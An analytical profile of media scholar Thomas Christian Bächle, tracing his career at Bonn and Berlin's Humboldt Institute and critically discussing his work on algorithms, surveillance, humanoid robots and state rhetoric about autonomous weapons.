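# Thomas Christian Bächle: career and work from Bonn to the Humboldt Institute in Berlin

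## Training, posts and research leadership

Thomas Christian Bächle is a German media scholar who studies how people imagine and describe algorithms, surveillance, robots and autonomous weapons, and how those ideas affect what they do with the technology. He took his doctorate at the University of Bonn and later joined Berlin's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), where he headed a research programme. Since about 2019 he has focused increasingly on the military use of artificial intelligence, often with co-authors.

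Media studies deals with the technologies through which people perceive the world and communicate about it. Media scholars who study a new device mostly ask about meaning and perception, such as what users take it to be, which hopes and fears they attach to it, and how far it continues older media.

In an essay for *encore*, HIIG's annual magazine, Bächle asks why the fake Tom Cruise videos that circulated online in early 2021 caused such unease, when people have doctored images for as long as photography has existed. Some commentators treat deepfakes as a new danger in themselves, while others see nothing new in the technology and want to discuss the social conditions in which fakes spread. Bächle looks for a position between the two. He argues that deepfakes are powerful because platforms have split the public into personalised feeds with little fact checking, audiences still consider the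 moving image the strongest record of reality, and people respond to a human face before they reflect. Even readers who have learned to distrust text can therefore be fooled by a familiar face. He hopes the unease will teach viewers to doubt what they see. His argument is an interpretation based on earlier literature, not on tests with viewers, and it remains open whether such doubt would extend to genuine footage.

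### Studies and the Bonn years

Bächle studied media studies, American language and literature, and political science at Bonn and the University of Aberdeen, finishing with a Magister Artium, the degree German universities awarded before they adopted the bachelor's and master's system. He then took an MA in "Digital Media – Technology and Cultural Form" at Goldsmiths College in London. He then earned a doctorate in media studies at Bonn, summa cum laude, with a thesis on the "myth of the algorithm", which was published as a book in 2014. HIIG's profile *Thomas Christian Bächle, Dr* lists these degrees without years, but gives 2009 to 2018 as the dates of his first long post, as a research assistant in Bonn's Department of Media Studies. He therefore probably wrote the thesis while working there.

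His subjects in those years were more varied than in his later work. He lectured on HIV awareness campaigns and the stigma they can create, the theatre director Christoph Schlingensief's blog about having cancer, trading algorithms as "non-human speculators", and how passengers use their phones on buses and trains. Alongside the Bonn post, he taught as a visiting professor in Barcelona (2012 to 2017), Istanbul (2015 to 2016) and Helsinki (2018).

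Several of his lasting collaborations began in Bonn. With the media scholar Caja Thimm he edited a volume on mobile media in 2014 and another in 2019 on whether the machine is friend or foe. Christoph Ernst, who holds a permanent research post in the same department, works on interfaces, the points at which people and machines exchange information. He later became Bächle's closest partner at Bonn in the work on weapons. Jens Schröter has been professor of media cultural studies at Bonn since 2015, according to *Jens Schroeter*, a profile by the German internet research centre CAIS. The roboticist Maren Bennewitz contributed engineering expertise. She, Bächle and Peter Regier wrote about sensors and humanoid robots in 2017, and in 2020 they contributed the entry on sensors to a handbook on the history of technology and the human being.

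Bächle also worked on the question of autonomy in Bonn before applying it to weapons. In December 2016 he, Thimm, Ernst and Schröter gave a joint talk on "autonomy" as a term in media ethics, and in a chapter published in 2018 the four examined in what sense a learning system can be called autonomous. Their example was the Differentiable Neural Computer, a system built by Google's parent company Alphabet.

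### Telemedicine at the Humboldt Institute

By the summer of 2018 Bächle was working at HIIG, whose researchers study how social, legal, economic and technical norms interact as societies digitise. The first project he led there, on telemedicine, ran from July 2018 to June 2019. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid for it from a research fund provided by Cisco Systems.

According to HIIG's *The Futures of Telemedicine*, the researchers asked how far political institutions and companies set the goals for digital health technology, and which kinds of medical monitoring people in different countries accept or reject as intrusive. They also studied legal questions of data protection, cybersecurity and liability, for instance when a therapist treats patients online from abroad, and asked how lawmakers could take account of cultural differences in acceptance.

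The main products were a conference in Berlin on 29 and 30 April 2019 and a book that followed in July. Bächle edited the book with Alina Wernick, a legal scholar at HIIG who was then finishing a thesis in Munich on patent law and open innovation. The contributors cover topics including nurse-run clinics in rural South Africa, data privacy in India, and telemedicine law in Brazil and Russia.

Bächle and Wernick (2019), in *The Futures of eHealth*, begin with the stories people tell about digital health. The World Health Organization's European office, for example, defines eHealth partly by its role in "strengthening health systems", so the definition already contains a promise. Bächle and Wernick then discuss the problems such promises leave out, starting with the reach of data collection. If location, shopping habits and social contacts can all be correlated with illness, almost any information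 may become medically relevant, and "once the data is there, it is very difficult not to use it". Chance correlations can then pass for knowledge, and doctors may overdiagnose.

Companies' profits from health data make this worse. Privacy may become a service for those who can afford it, while poorer patients give up their data, for example in return for a discount. Bächle and Wernick see the same risk between countries, where richer ones could extract data from regions with weaker protection. They don't take a side on whether digital health frees patients or controls them. A self-tracking device can make a patient more independent of the doctor, but it can also make staying healthy a duty that the patient alone has to fulfil.

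In the legal part of the introduction, Bächle and Wernick note that a patient who uses one digital service may have to consent separately to data processing, the disclosure of confidential information, the treatment and taking part in research, and that each consent has a different legal meaning. Liability depends on whether hardware, software or a health professional caused the damage. Wellness apps fall outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and even the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's common privacy law, refers back to national rules on health data at several points. They conclude that harmonising the law will not remove the uncertainty, and they recommend comparing countries.

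All this describes the problems without measuring them, and some of it reads as a warning about tendencies. The book also records what conference attendees expected by 2040, including a move from wearables to "insideables" that track the body from within. One of the policy measures they proposed was a "Cyborg Human Parity Act".

### The Digital Society programme

Bächle's larger role at HIIG was leading its research programme on the digital society, at first with Christian Katzenbach, a communication scholar who is now a professor at the University of Bremen (HIIG, *Christian Katzenbach, Prof. Dr*). HIIG gives no dates for Bächle's time as head. According to the London School of Economics (*Christian Katzenbach*), the two men headed the programme together from 2017 to 2021, but those are Katzenbach's dates, and Bächle held his post in Bonn until 2018. Bächle was head by July 2019, according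 to the author notes in the eHealth volume, and still was in January 2022, after Katzenbach's term had ended.

The programme started from a concern that empirical studies usually examine only a small, clearly defined part of a much larger change, and that established theories might not capture that change at all. HIIG's *The evolving digital society* divides the resulting work into concepts, discourses and materialities. Researchers working on concepts tested whether inherited ideas such as democracy, regulation and innovation still fit. Those working on discourses studied how public talk gives meaning to terms like "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", and why a metaphor such as "the cloud" is not neutral. Those working on materialities studied devices, from robots to self-trackers, and their effects on human agency and social relationships. Bächle's own research touches all three, though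 discourse features most strongly in his later work on weapons.

Katzenbach and Bächle applied the work on concepts in a 2019 special issue of *Internet Policy Review*, an open access journal that HIIG has published since 2012. They titled it "Defining Concepts of the Digital Society" and set out to collect reference articles on terms that researchers use constantly and often loosely. The same issue of the journal included an article on "platformisation" by Thomas Poell, David Nieborg and José van Dijck. Bächle later used this article in the deepfakes essay to support the point about fragmented media.

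The programme also included a public lecture series, "Making sense of the digital society". HIIG launched it in 2017 with the Federal Agency for Civic Education, a German government body that promotes political education. The series aims to develop a European perspective on digital change, according to HIIG's *Lecture series*. Bächle organised many of the evenings between 2022 and 2024, usually with Lena Marie Henkes. The speakers included Kanta Dihal on how different cultures see intelligent machines, Rob Kitchin on smart cities and Kim Lane Scheppele on surveillance and the decline of democracies.

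He also interviewed speakers, including the Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, in a conversation printed in *encore*. Müller attributed the threat to democracy to a business model that certain people chose, and which has drained advertising money from local newspapers, rather than to social media in themselves. Bächle began by asking about the traditional mass media rather than platforms, much as he looks for older precedents in his essay on deepfakes.

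### Guest posts in Berlin and Tokyo

While at HIIG, Bächle held two temporary posts elsewhere. He was guest professor for media studies and digital media at the Hermann von Helmholtz Centre for Cultural Techniques at Humboldt University in Berlin from April 2019 through the academic year 2019/20. From January to October 2020 he was a fellow at the Cognitive Science Lab of Waseda University in Tokyo, funded by the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. The stay was for his Habilitation, the German postdoctoral qualification for a professorship, in which he compares Japanese and European views of the humanoid robot. He also held short teaching posts at Lüneburg, Potsdam and St. Gallen in 2020 and 2021.

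### The journal and the return to Bonn

In April 2022, Bächle became managing editor of *Internet Policy Review* and returned to Bonn as a researcher while keeping his position in Berlin. The journal's page about him, *Thomas Christian Bächle*, describes the editorship as "interim". The page is undated and still lists him as co-head of the HIIG programme, so it does not show whether he is still managing editor.

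The Bonn job is part of the research network "Meaningful Human Control", named after the demand that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Jutta Weber, a media sociologist at Paderborn University, leads the network. She had attended an event on autonomous weapons that Bächle and Ernst held at HIIG in July 2019. Researchers from Bonn, Hamburg, Hannover and the Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences take part, and the German research ministry provided about 2.25 million euros for four years, as Paderborn University's *Under control?* reports. The network was also meant to reach people outside universities and the West. Its plans included a documentary film and "walkshops" with security politicians, and in May 2024 fellows from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe met in Paderborn.

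Ernst leads the Bonn part of the network, and Bächle is its senior researcher. Their project concerns the interface between soldier and machine. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* lists the questions: where people should be able to intervene, who decides this, and how engineers build that ability into the equipment. HIIG ran a separate project on autonomous weapons with the Bonn team.

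People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon system. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) quote the US Defense Department's definition of a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This defines the weapon by what it does and leaves open what kind of machine it is. Bächle and Bareis note that people use the term for drones, ground and sea vehicles, robot soldiers and even computer viruses. The definition also does not require artificial intelligence. Anja Dahlmann, an arms control researcher writing in *encore*, counts as autonomous the American Phalanx, a ship-mounted system that has been shooting down incoming missiles for decades. Whether someone says autonomous weapons "already exist" or "do not exist yet" therefore depends a good deal on which machines they mean.

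Jascha Bareis, who co-edited that book, is a political scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and an associate researcher at HIIG. He studies political communication and hype around technology. He and Bächle have worked together since at least 2020, mainly on how states talk about military AI. Xiran Liu and Bächle wrote the book's chapter on China while she was a master's student in communication science at the University of Zurich.

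### Present position

The contributor notes to the 2025 book list Bächle as head of the Digital Society programme. By June 2026 HIIG referred to that role in the past tense, and it now lists him as an associated researcher. His headship therefore seems to have ended in 2025 or the first half of 2026, but HIIG does not give the date, and no announcement of a new post has been found.

Bächle's position at Bonn is uncertain because the network's four years of funding were due to run out in the spring of 2026. HIIG still describes him as a researcher there, which may mean that the project was extended or that nobody has updated the entry.

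The profile also lists the Habilitation as work in progress, and there is no sign so far that he has completed it. He has continued to publish on its subject, most recently in a 2026 handbook chapter on humanoid robots as media. He has also continued his research on weapons. In February 2026 he and Ernst spoke in Hamburg about platforms in military AI, and in March he lectured at the university of the German armed forces there.

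## Algorithms, surveillance and humanoid robots

Before Bächle studied weapons, he wrote mostly about what happens when computers process information about people. A computer can process fitness or anger only through data that stand for them, such as a step count or the position of the lips, and someone has to choose those data. Bächle studies how people come to mistake the data for the person, and who gains power when they do.

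### The computable human

His doctoral thesis appeared as *Mythos Algorithmus* (2014), whose subtitle means "the fabrication of the computerisable human". An algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning an input into a result, such as the steps for sorting a list, but the book is mainly about a way of thinking that Bächle calls the "logic of the algorithm". According to the publisher's description, he asks why intelligent machines and artificial life lead people to believe that the boundary between nature and technology is dissolving. He traces this belief to a cultural logic, specific to its time, in which people explain human beings through technology.

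In cultural studies, "myth" usually means a view with a particular history that people take for the natural order of things. For Bächle, the logic of the algorithm becomes a myth when people use it to interpret everything, so that they see thinking, feeling, the body and life only in its terms. The third chapter is called "Der algorithmisierte Mensch als Mythos der Gegenwart", or "the algorithmised human as a myth of the present".

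"Fabrication" here means that people become what they are described as, at least in the eyes of those who use the description. One example is emotion analytics, software that infers feelings from faces, voices and gestures, which Bächle discusses in *New Media, New Data and a Dark Foreboding* (2024), a later essay for the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. Many such programs build on the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of visible muscle movements in the face. The software breaks an expression down into these movements and looks up the emotion that supposedly belongs to them. Raised cheeks and lifted corners of the mouth, for instance, are labelled "happiness". Bächle objects that this ignores social and cultural context and assumes that everyone expresses emotions in the same way. FACS itself only codes the movements, so his objection applies to the separate rules that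 link them to emotions.

Suppose airport police use such software and it labels a traveller's face as concealed anger. Officers question the traveller because of the label, although nobody has established that the traveller is angry. Other passengers hear about it and practise a calm face for the checkpoint. The label has changed how both officers and passengers behave, even though it may be wrong. Bächle makes the general point by adapting the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that situations people define as real have real consequences. In his version, the programmers of surveillance systems define the situations.

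According to the publisher's description, only sexual desire, pain and ecstasy raise the question of whether a person can escape the logic of the algorithm. HIIG also lists shorter pieces by Bächle on related subjects. A 2013 conference paper is about people who use social media as they destroy their own bodies, and its subtitle connects this with resistance to "self-optimization". A 2014 chapter on pornography has a subtitle about sexual scripts becoming uniform, so he does not seem to have considered desire a sure way to escape algorithmic logic.

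The thesis is hard to test because, if people can see themselves only through the logic of the algorithm, any counterexample could count as another product of that logic. People also compared themselves to clocks and steam engines long before computers, so the argument depends on what algorithms have added. One plausible answer is that institutions can act on a computer's description of a person automatically and on a large scale, for example by refusing loans, which they could not do with a comparison to clockwork.

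### The algorithm as technique and figure of speech

Bächle's second book, *Digitales Wissen, Daten und Überwachung zur Einführung* (2016), is an introduction to digital knowledge, data and surveillance. He calls the algorithm both a *Kulturtechnik* and a *Diskursfigur* in the title of the opening chapter. German media scholars use *Kulturtechnik*, "cultural technique", for practices such as writing, counting and mapmaking, which affect what a society can know and do. A *Diskursfigur* is something people invoke in public discussion to explain or justify events.

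A refused bank loan shows the difference between the algorithm as a technique and as a figure of speech. The technique is a calculation that turns income and payment history into a score, and an expert can check what it does and where it fails. When the clerk tells the customer that "the algorithm decided", the figure of speech presents this procedure as an actor and leaves out the managers who chose the cut-off. Both need study, because the calculation alone doesn't explain why the customer gives up, and the score has effects whatever people call it. Bächle has a section on what algorithms can and cannot do and another, with a question mark in its heading, on whether they are "autonomous actors".

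He treats big data in a similar way, in a chapter on the "rhetoric of data". In one section heading he asks whether large amounts of data equal objective knowledge, and answers with "the myth of big data". In another he separates data, raw data and metadata from facts. This distinction matters because a record depends on what somebody decided to count. A million arrest records, for example, show where the police made arrests, which may differ from where people committed crimes. Ten million would show the pattern of arrests more precisely, but wouldn't correct that difference.

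In a later chapter, *Narrative der digitalen Überwachung*, Bächle (2020) examines why people nevertheless believe in the objectivity of data. He argues that expectations of digital technology combine Enlightenment ideas with Judeo-Christian motifs. Politicians, journalists and scientists therefore see digital surveillance as all-knowing, able to reveal the truth about a person and to provide for people as God would. These stories also influence whether people see surveillance as protection or a threat.

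If he is right, critics who warn that a system sees everything help to sell it by spreading that belief. Bächle himself comes close to such a warning in the 2024 essay, where he calls surveillance by platforms "almost all-encompassing".

Dietmar Kammerer reviewed the 2016 book in the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft* in 2017. The book's last chapter, which leads on to the essay, ends with a section on profiling. Bächle describes profiling as producing "identity fictions" of a probable future.

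### Surveillance as observation, simulation and weapon

The essay appeared again in 2025 in *Eyes Everywhere*, a volume on surveillance and data retention under the EU Charter. Bächle describes how the purpose of surveillance has widened from state control to profit and then to attack. He also describes how its object has widened from what people do to what they will probably do, and finally to what they think and feel.

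Bächle starts with observation, such as a police officer listening to a phone call. From the 18th century, states did most of this observation, for administration and control. They could not record every conversation, but people who thought that someone might be listening changed their behaviour anyway, which lawyers call a "chilling effect". On digital platforms, by contrast, most users know that companies record and analyse their communications, and they accept this, ignore it or find the free services worth it. The companies want to make money from the data, but states want it too. His example is the proposal by EU policymakers to make messaging providers scan messages for illegal content.

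Surveillance becomes simulation when it is used to anticipate events that have not happened yet. In profiling, the standard example, a system compares a person's data with those of a group and estimates the person's future behaviour from what members of that group did before. Bächle calls "persons who behaved similarly in the past" a purely mathematical fiction, because the group exists only in the calculation. He adds that the individual, literally "indivisible", is split into markers such as age, gender and patterns of behaviour.

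A reader who signed as Laubeiter disputed this in a comment under the essay at Verfassungsblog. The reader wrote that social media companies successfully use exactly this kind of mathematics to predict and steer what people do, and asked what was fictitious about it. The objection is good but not decisive. Suppose 3 per cent of a population will do something, and 30 per cent of those who fit a certain profile will. The profile makes a correct guess about ten times as likely, yet it is still wrong about seven in ten of the people it picks out. The prediction about the group can therefore be sound while the claim about a particular member is false. These errors matter very little to an advertiser, but Bächle's stronger point is about what happens when someone uses the same method to choose whom to arrest or kill.

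Bächle's first example of surveillance as a weapon is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments for fighting terrorism and crime. It infiltrates a phone, for instance through a messaging service, and collects contacts, communications and other content. A government can use this material to threaten or blackmail journalists and political opponents, and because it buys the spyware from a private company, it doesn't need a large intelligence operation of its own. Bächle argues that much of this can escape legal oversight because the official purpose is fighting crime.

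Bächle then turns to open war. According to journalists, Israel's Lavender system used surveillance data to identify suspected Hamas operatives in Gaza. The American company Palantir promotes a system that gathers all available data, analyses possible courses of action and recommends some of them in ordinary language. Ukraine uses some of these functions against the Russian invasion. Bächle sees these systems as using the scoring techniques of commercial platforms to identify likely enemy combatants instead of likely customers. He asks whether such a system should count as an autonomous weapon, since the step from recommendation to decision can be small.

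Pegasus and Lavender differ, however. Pegasus gives its user the actual messages on a phone, so it is observation put to hostile use. Lavender, as the journalists describe it, infers who belongs to an armed group, so it also involves simulation. Errors are much easier to discover with Pegasus, because someone can reread the messages. Bächle's evidence is also uneven. He relies on press reports for Lavender and partly on the company's promotional material for Palantir, and he says so in both cases.

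The essay ends with emotion analytics, which Bächle thinks may be "a much more powerful sword" than surveillance in war. Some of these systems supposedly detect feelings that a person is trying to hide. A government could present the output as impartial proof of disloyalty, and a denial would seem to confirm that the person was hiding something. Bächle fears a return to criminal law that punishes attitudes instead of acts. He points to the mass use of emotion recognition in China but describes no particular case.

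An unreliable technique can still be powerful. A polygraph, which Bächle mentions as a forerunner of emotion analytics, can do harm without detecting lies as long as officials trust it. He offers a forecast rather than evidence of how far courts and police will trust emotion analytics. Laubeiter also asked whether democratic oversight and judicial review would make these technologies acceptable. They might help a good deal with spyware, since Bächle objects partly to the lack of oversight. They would help less with emotion analytics, because a judge would still have to rely on a measurement that Bächle considers unsound.

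### Robots that sense and imitate

Emotion analytics depends on people showing their feelings to a machine, which humanoid robots encourage them to do. Bächle has worked on these robots since at least 2017, when he published *Sensor und Sinnlichkeit* with the roboticists Peter Regier and Maren Bennewitz. The title plays on the German words for "sensor" and "sensuousness". The three treat humanoid robots as "self-learning social interfaces" and, in the subtitle, connect them with the "obsolescence of the implicit". The paper appeared in *Medien, Interfaces und implizites Wissen*, a journal issue on how media relate to implicit knowledge.

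Implicit knowledge is what people can do without being able to explain how. Most adults know how firmly to hold an egg and how close to stand to a stranger, but few could state the pressure or the distance. A robot needs numbers for both, so its sensors measure force and distance, and a learning system can work out suitable values from many examples. In a talk at Bonn in 2017, Bächle and Regier called this process the "explication" of implicit knowledge.

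It is less clear whether this makes implicit knowledge obsolete. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, which engineers usually cannot read as rules, just as a person cannot state the rule for holding an egg. The knowledge is then computable but not explicit in the everyday sense. People also still have to judge whether the robot is standing too close.

Bächle followed this with a 2020 chapter on humanoid social robots and the imitation of emotion, "Die Spur des simulierten Anderen" ("The trace of the simulated other"). He had spoken on the subject in Cottbus in 2018, and did so again in 2022 at an event on "robot love" at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Whether a robot could ever feel anything hardly matters for its effect on people. Bächle explains in the surveillance essay that human-like design prompts people to use more gestures, facial expressions and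 tones of voice. A robot that smiles is likely to get a smile back, which its camera can record as data about the person's real emotions.

### Japan and Europe

Bächle's Habilitation thesis is a media theory of the humanoid robot that compares Japanese and European interpretations of artificial intelligence. He seems to be wary of the familiar story that the Japanese welcome robots as companions while Europeans fear them as rivals. He called a talk in June 2021 "The Making of »Japanese Robot Culture«", with the last three words in quotation marks, which suggests that he wants to examine how people built up this image instead of assuming it is true.

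In July 2021, Bächle spoke about interaction with robots in Japan and the "Eurocentric concept of agency" at an online conference held by the University of Bremen. European philosophers have often tied agency, the capacity to act, to an individual with their own intentions. On that view, a robot either has agency or merely appears to. A comparison with Japan could show whether people there approach the question differently, for instance by looking at how the robot and the person behave towards each other. Bächle has not yet published the full comparison. He will have to account for differences within Japan and within Europe, which may be as large as those between them.

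### What it means to call a robot a medium

The most recent statement of the theory is Bächle's handbook chapter *Theorising Humanoid Robots as Media* (2026). He starts from the premise that AI itself is becoming a medium, with humanoid robots as a special class of it. He describes the robot as a social interface, which people interact with much as they do with one another, and as an "epistemological interface", which makes new kinds of knowledge computable. He also treats it as an artificial human that is both an object and a source of imagination.

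A hospital robot that brings patients water can be considered as a tool or as a medium. As a tool, it is good if the water arrives quickly and nobody trips over it. By that standard a trolley would do, and the robot's face is a waste of money. As a medium, the robot also carries information between people and institutions, and its face has a function. It invites patients to talk, and the hospital may learn from their voices and expressions that they are lonely or in pain. Considering the robot as a medium also means considering what patients believe about it. They have probably seen robots in films and expect this one to understand them.

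The concept has drawbacks. Smart speakers and watches also collect voices and gestures, as Bächle notes in the surveillance essay, so being an interface does not set humanoid robots apart. In his account, they differ mainly because they are artificial humans and people bring so much imagination to them. "Tool" also remains the better word for some purposes. If the robot spills hot tea on a patient, a theory of media does little to help the hospital determine whether the gripper failed and who is liable.

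## Autonomous weapons as political communication

In his work on robots, Bächle studies what people believe about a machine and how they act on those beliefs. He studies autonomous weapons the same way, but here the people are mostly government officials, whose beliefs appear in strategy papers and legal definitions. He has done much of this research with Jascha Bareis, his co-editor on *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*.

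Bächle and Bareis make the main argument in two joint texts, a 2022 paper comparing American and Chinese documents and the introduction to the 2025 book. Both texts are also part of Bareis's doctoral dissertation. In *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, Bareis (2025) puts his share at about 50 per cent of the first text and 65 per cent of the second. He did most of the research on military doctrine for the 2022 paper, so Bächle probably contributed more of its theory. The book lists Bareis as first author of the introduction, while HIIG lists Bächle first.

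### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Both texts draw on the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary, which the science scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. The term refers to a society's shared vision of a desirable future, which its institutions uphold and which people expect science and technology to bring about. Jasanoff and Kim used it to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented themselves as regulators who would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

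One person's vision therefore becomes an imaginary only when institutions repeat it in public and act on it. Imaginaries also include shared fears of what an invention might do and of what might happen if the country fails to innovate. The fear of falling behind matters most in an arms race.

Such talk can be performative, meaning it helps bring about what it describes. Bareis argues in the dissertation that governments proclaiming an "AI race" also spend large sums on competing in it. He has since come to think that "imaginary" and similar terms don't fully capture how states use the future. He wants researchers to study hype as well, by which he means bold promises that attract attention and narrow the range of futures the public discusses.

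### The United States and China compared

For the 2022 paper, Bächle and Bareis collected 38 documents, 25 American and 13 Chinese, published between March 2011 and April 2022. Twelve are papers and statements for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The rest include the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, Chinese defence white papers, both countries' plans for AI, and an American policy paper on self-driving cars.

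Neither author reads Chinese, so they used only documents available in translation. They argue that this suits their purpose, because a government that publishes in English is addressing its allies and rivals. But this selection leaves out what Chinese officers write for each other.

The two authors interpret these documents as political messages. A government can use a strategy paper to reassure people at home and warn a rival abroad, and a technical definition to keep its options open. They call autonomous weapons "signifiers" because each state gives the term a meaning that serves its interests.

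Bächle and Bareis find in the American documents the story of a leading power that could lose its lead. In a January 2015 speech on the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to preserve military superiority through new technology, the deputy secretary of defence warned that the country's technological "overmatch" was eroding. Later strategies present AI and data as ways to stay ahead. In Geneva in 2018, US diplomats added the humanitarian argument that autonomous functions would make commanders more aware of civilians and strikes more accurate. Bächle and Bareis object that this equates military progress with humanitarian progress.

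The Chinese story changes over time. In 2003 the Communist Party and the army announced the "Three Warfares", a doctrine for winning conflicts through psychological pressure, the media and the law. The legal part, or "lawfare", includes using vague rules and loopholes to widen China's options and restrict an opponent's. China also aimed to develop a few weapons that its enemies would fear most, rather than match the United States in every field. Bächle and Bareis describe this as the outlook of an underdog.

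They see more confidence in China after 2016, when 280 million people there watched the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government called for a "first-mover advantage". In a 2019 defence white paper, it promised never to seek hegemony but insisted that Taiwan "must be and will be reunited" with China.

### Two definitions that leave room

Bächle and Bareis argue that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that selects and engages targets, is too broad because it includes ordinary automation. The Phalanx naval gun already meets it. The definition would therefore put a new weapon that learns and behaves unpredictably in the same class as a gun that hardly any regulators have worried about.

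They add that, by this definition, the United States already had autonomous weapons when briefings for Congress stated that it had none. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019), one of these briefings, distinguishes supervised weapons from "lethal autonomous weapon systems". If Phalanx counts as supervised, the denial is consistent with the briefing's own categories but not with the directive.

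China's definition sets the bar very high. In April 2018 its diplomats listed five characteristics that a lethal autonomous weapon should have at a minimum:

- it carries enough force to kill;
- it works without human control during the entire task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

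Bächle and Bareis call the third condition absurd, since every machine depends on supplies and infrastructure. An army would also have little use for a weapon it cannot switch off, so China would give up almost nothing under a ban on such weapons.

Either definition can help a state avoid new rules. If the definition sets a low bar, new weapons look like a continuation of old ones that nobody thought needed regulating, whereas a high bar implies that the weapons do not exist yet and there is nothing to regulate. Bächle and Bareis conclude that both governments deliberately exploit this ambiguity. They also criticise Germany and France for proposing a non-binding declaration, which they regard as a fig leaf.

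The argument is more convincing for China than for the United States. A ban that used the Pentagon's broad definition would cover more weapons, including Phalanx, so breadth alone is not a loophole. The broad definition helps the United States only if other states are unwilling to ban defensive guns that navies have used for decades. The Pentagon also uses the definition to help determine which weapons need approval from senior officials. The documents show that vagueness is useful to both governments, but not that either chose it for that reason.

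It is also unclear how much the dispute over definitions delays regulation. States still have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, yet more than 70 supported a binding standard of human control at a UN session in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

### A change in wording that was not new

Bächle and Bareis also argue that American rhetoric hardened between 2020 and 2022, but their evidence is poor. They note that a briefing from December 2020 mentions "potential U.S. adversaries" whose weapons might compel the United States to develop its own, while the November 2021 version refers to "U.S. competitors" instead. They see this change as a carefully planned signal, although "competitor" is, if anything, the milder word.

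They then quote a 2022 paper for Congress, which says that human judgement over force does not require manual control of the weapon, only "broader human involvement" in decisions about its use. They take this as a new weakening of American standards, although the Congressional Research Service had published almost the same sentence in March 2019. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the Geneva talks, had also explained that the Pentagon's directive reflected "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting decisions.

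The briefings are also unsuitable for this purpose because they do not state US policy. Nonpartisan analysts at the Congressional Research Service write them to inform members of Congress. Bächle and Bareis nevertheless attribute the wording to "the US Congress" and "the USA".

In 2019 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* stated plainly that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons and was not developing any. The 2026 version omits that statement, and according to it senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the country is developing such weapons or has already done so. The later wording would have supported Bächle and Bareis better, because it has the kind of ambiguity they describe. Congress has asked for more information, including annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

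An earlier essay by Elsa Kania, an expert on the Chinese military, supports Bächle and Bareis's interpretation of China. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's position as ambiguous. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons that would cover only their use. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. In the version on the website Lawfare, Kania also notes that China had supported a legally binding agreement in December 2016 but did not mention this in its April 2018 paper. Bächle and Bareis cite the essay, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

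### How accounts of weapons help to create them

In the 2025 volume, Bächle and Bareis widen the subject from governments to anyone who describes autonomous weapons, including film-makers, journalists and philosophers. The twelve chapters after the introduction cover topics ranging from American air power to female-looking robots in film.

Most books on autonomous weapons begin with the question of whether their use is legal or moral. The two editors call this a first-order approach and propose a second-order one, which involves studying how the ethical debate itself affects what people take the weapons to be. They write that "ethical discourses co-create the realities of their object".

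If philosophers debate whether a robot would commit fewer war crimes than a soldier, their readers will imagine a machine that makes moral choices, whatever the philosophers conclude, and a ministry may fund research to build one. Fiction can affect planning more directly when planners use invented accounts of the future to inform their decisions, which the editors call "red teaming". The editors speak of "realities" because the term covers not only imaginaries but also simulations, advertising and popular films, which need not express a future that any institution wants.

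Films plausibly influence which weapons people fear, but the editors offer little evidence in the introduction that films also influence which weapons armies build. Such evidence would have to come from budgets and design decisions. Their approach also does not replace moral judgement, and they make such a judgement themselves when they write of human rights violations in Gaza.

The introduction contains six reflections, the last two on machine autonomy and the relationship between humans and machines. The first is about secrecy. States classify most weapons development, so outsiders fill the gaps with rumour and imagination, and the arms industry profits from the fascination. The editors' main example is DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, which President Eisenhower founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In a promotional video, the agency presents itself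 as "the initiator, not the victim of strategic technological surprises". The public learned of Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, only after Google employees protested. Private companies now hold some of this power. Elon Musk, for instance, could decide whether Ukraine could use his Starlink satellites.

In the second reflection, the editors trace people's fascination with autonomous weapons, and their fear of them, to two older stories about technology. People use it to master nature in one story and to extend the soldier's reach and strength in the other, from the bow and arrow to Pervitin, a methamphetamine that soldiers took in the Second World War. Both stories are about control, so both come with the fear of losing it. Films such as *The Terminator* and campaigners against "killer robots" draw on this fear.

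### Deterrence and the comparison with guns

The third reflection is about using talk as a weapon. A government that hints at having powerful military AI may deter an enemy without showing that it works, because the enemy cannot check and has to allow for the possibility that it does. The names given to military systems add to the effect. Israel's army calls one of its target recommendation systems Habsora, "the gospel", and the developer of Ukraine's GIS Arta, which speeds up artillery strikes, has called it "Uber for Artillery". According to the editors, such names also make it harder for the public to understand what the systems do.

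Bächle and Bareis contrast this attention with the neglect of ordinary firearms. They report 48,830 gun deaths in the United States in 2021 and 22,309 in Mexico in 2022. They also compare the US firearm and ammunition industry, which accounted for $80.73 billion of economic activity in 2022, with a world market for military AI of $7.4 billion. They conclude that conventional guns currently do more harm than AI-assisted weapons, and that the debate about future warfare seems "strangely detached" from this.

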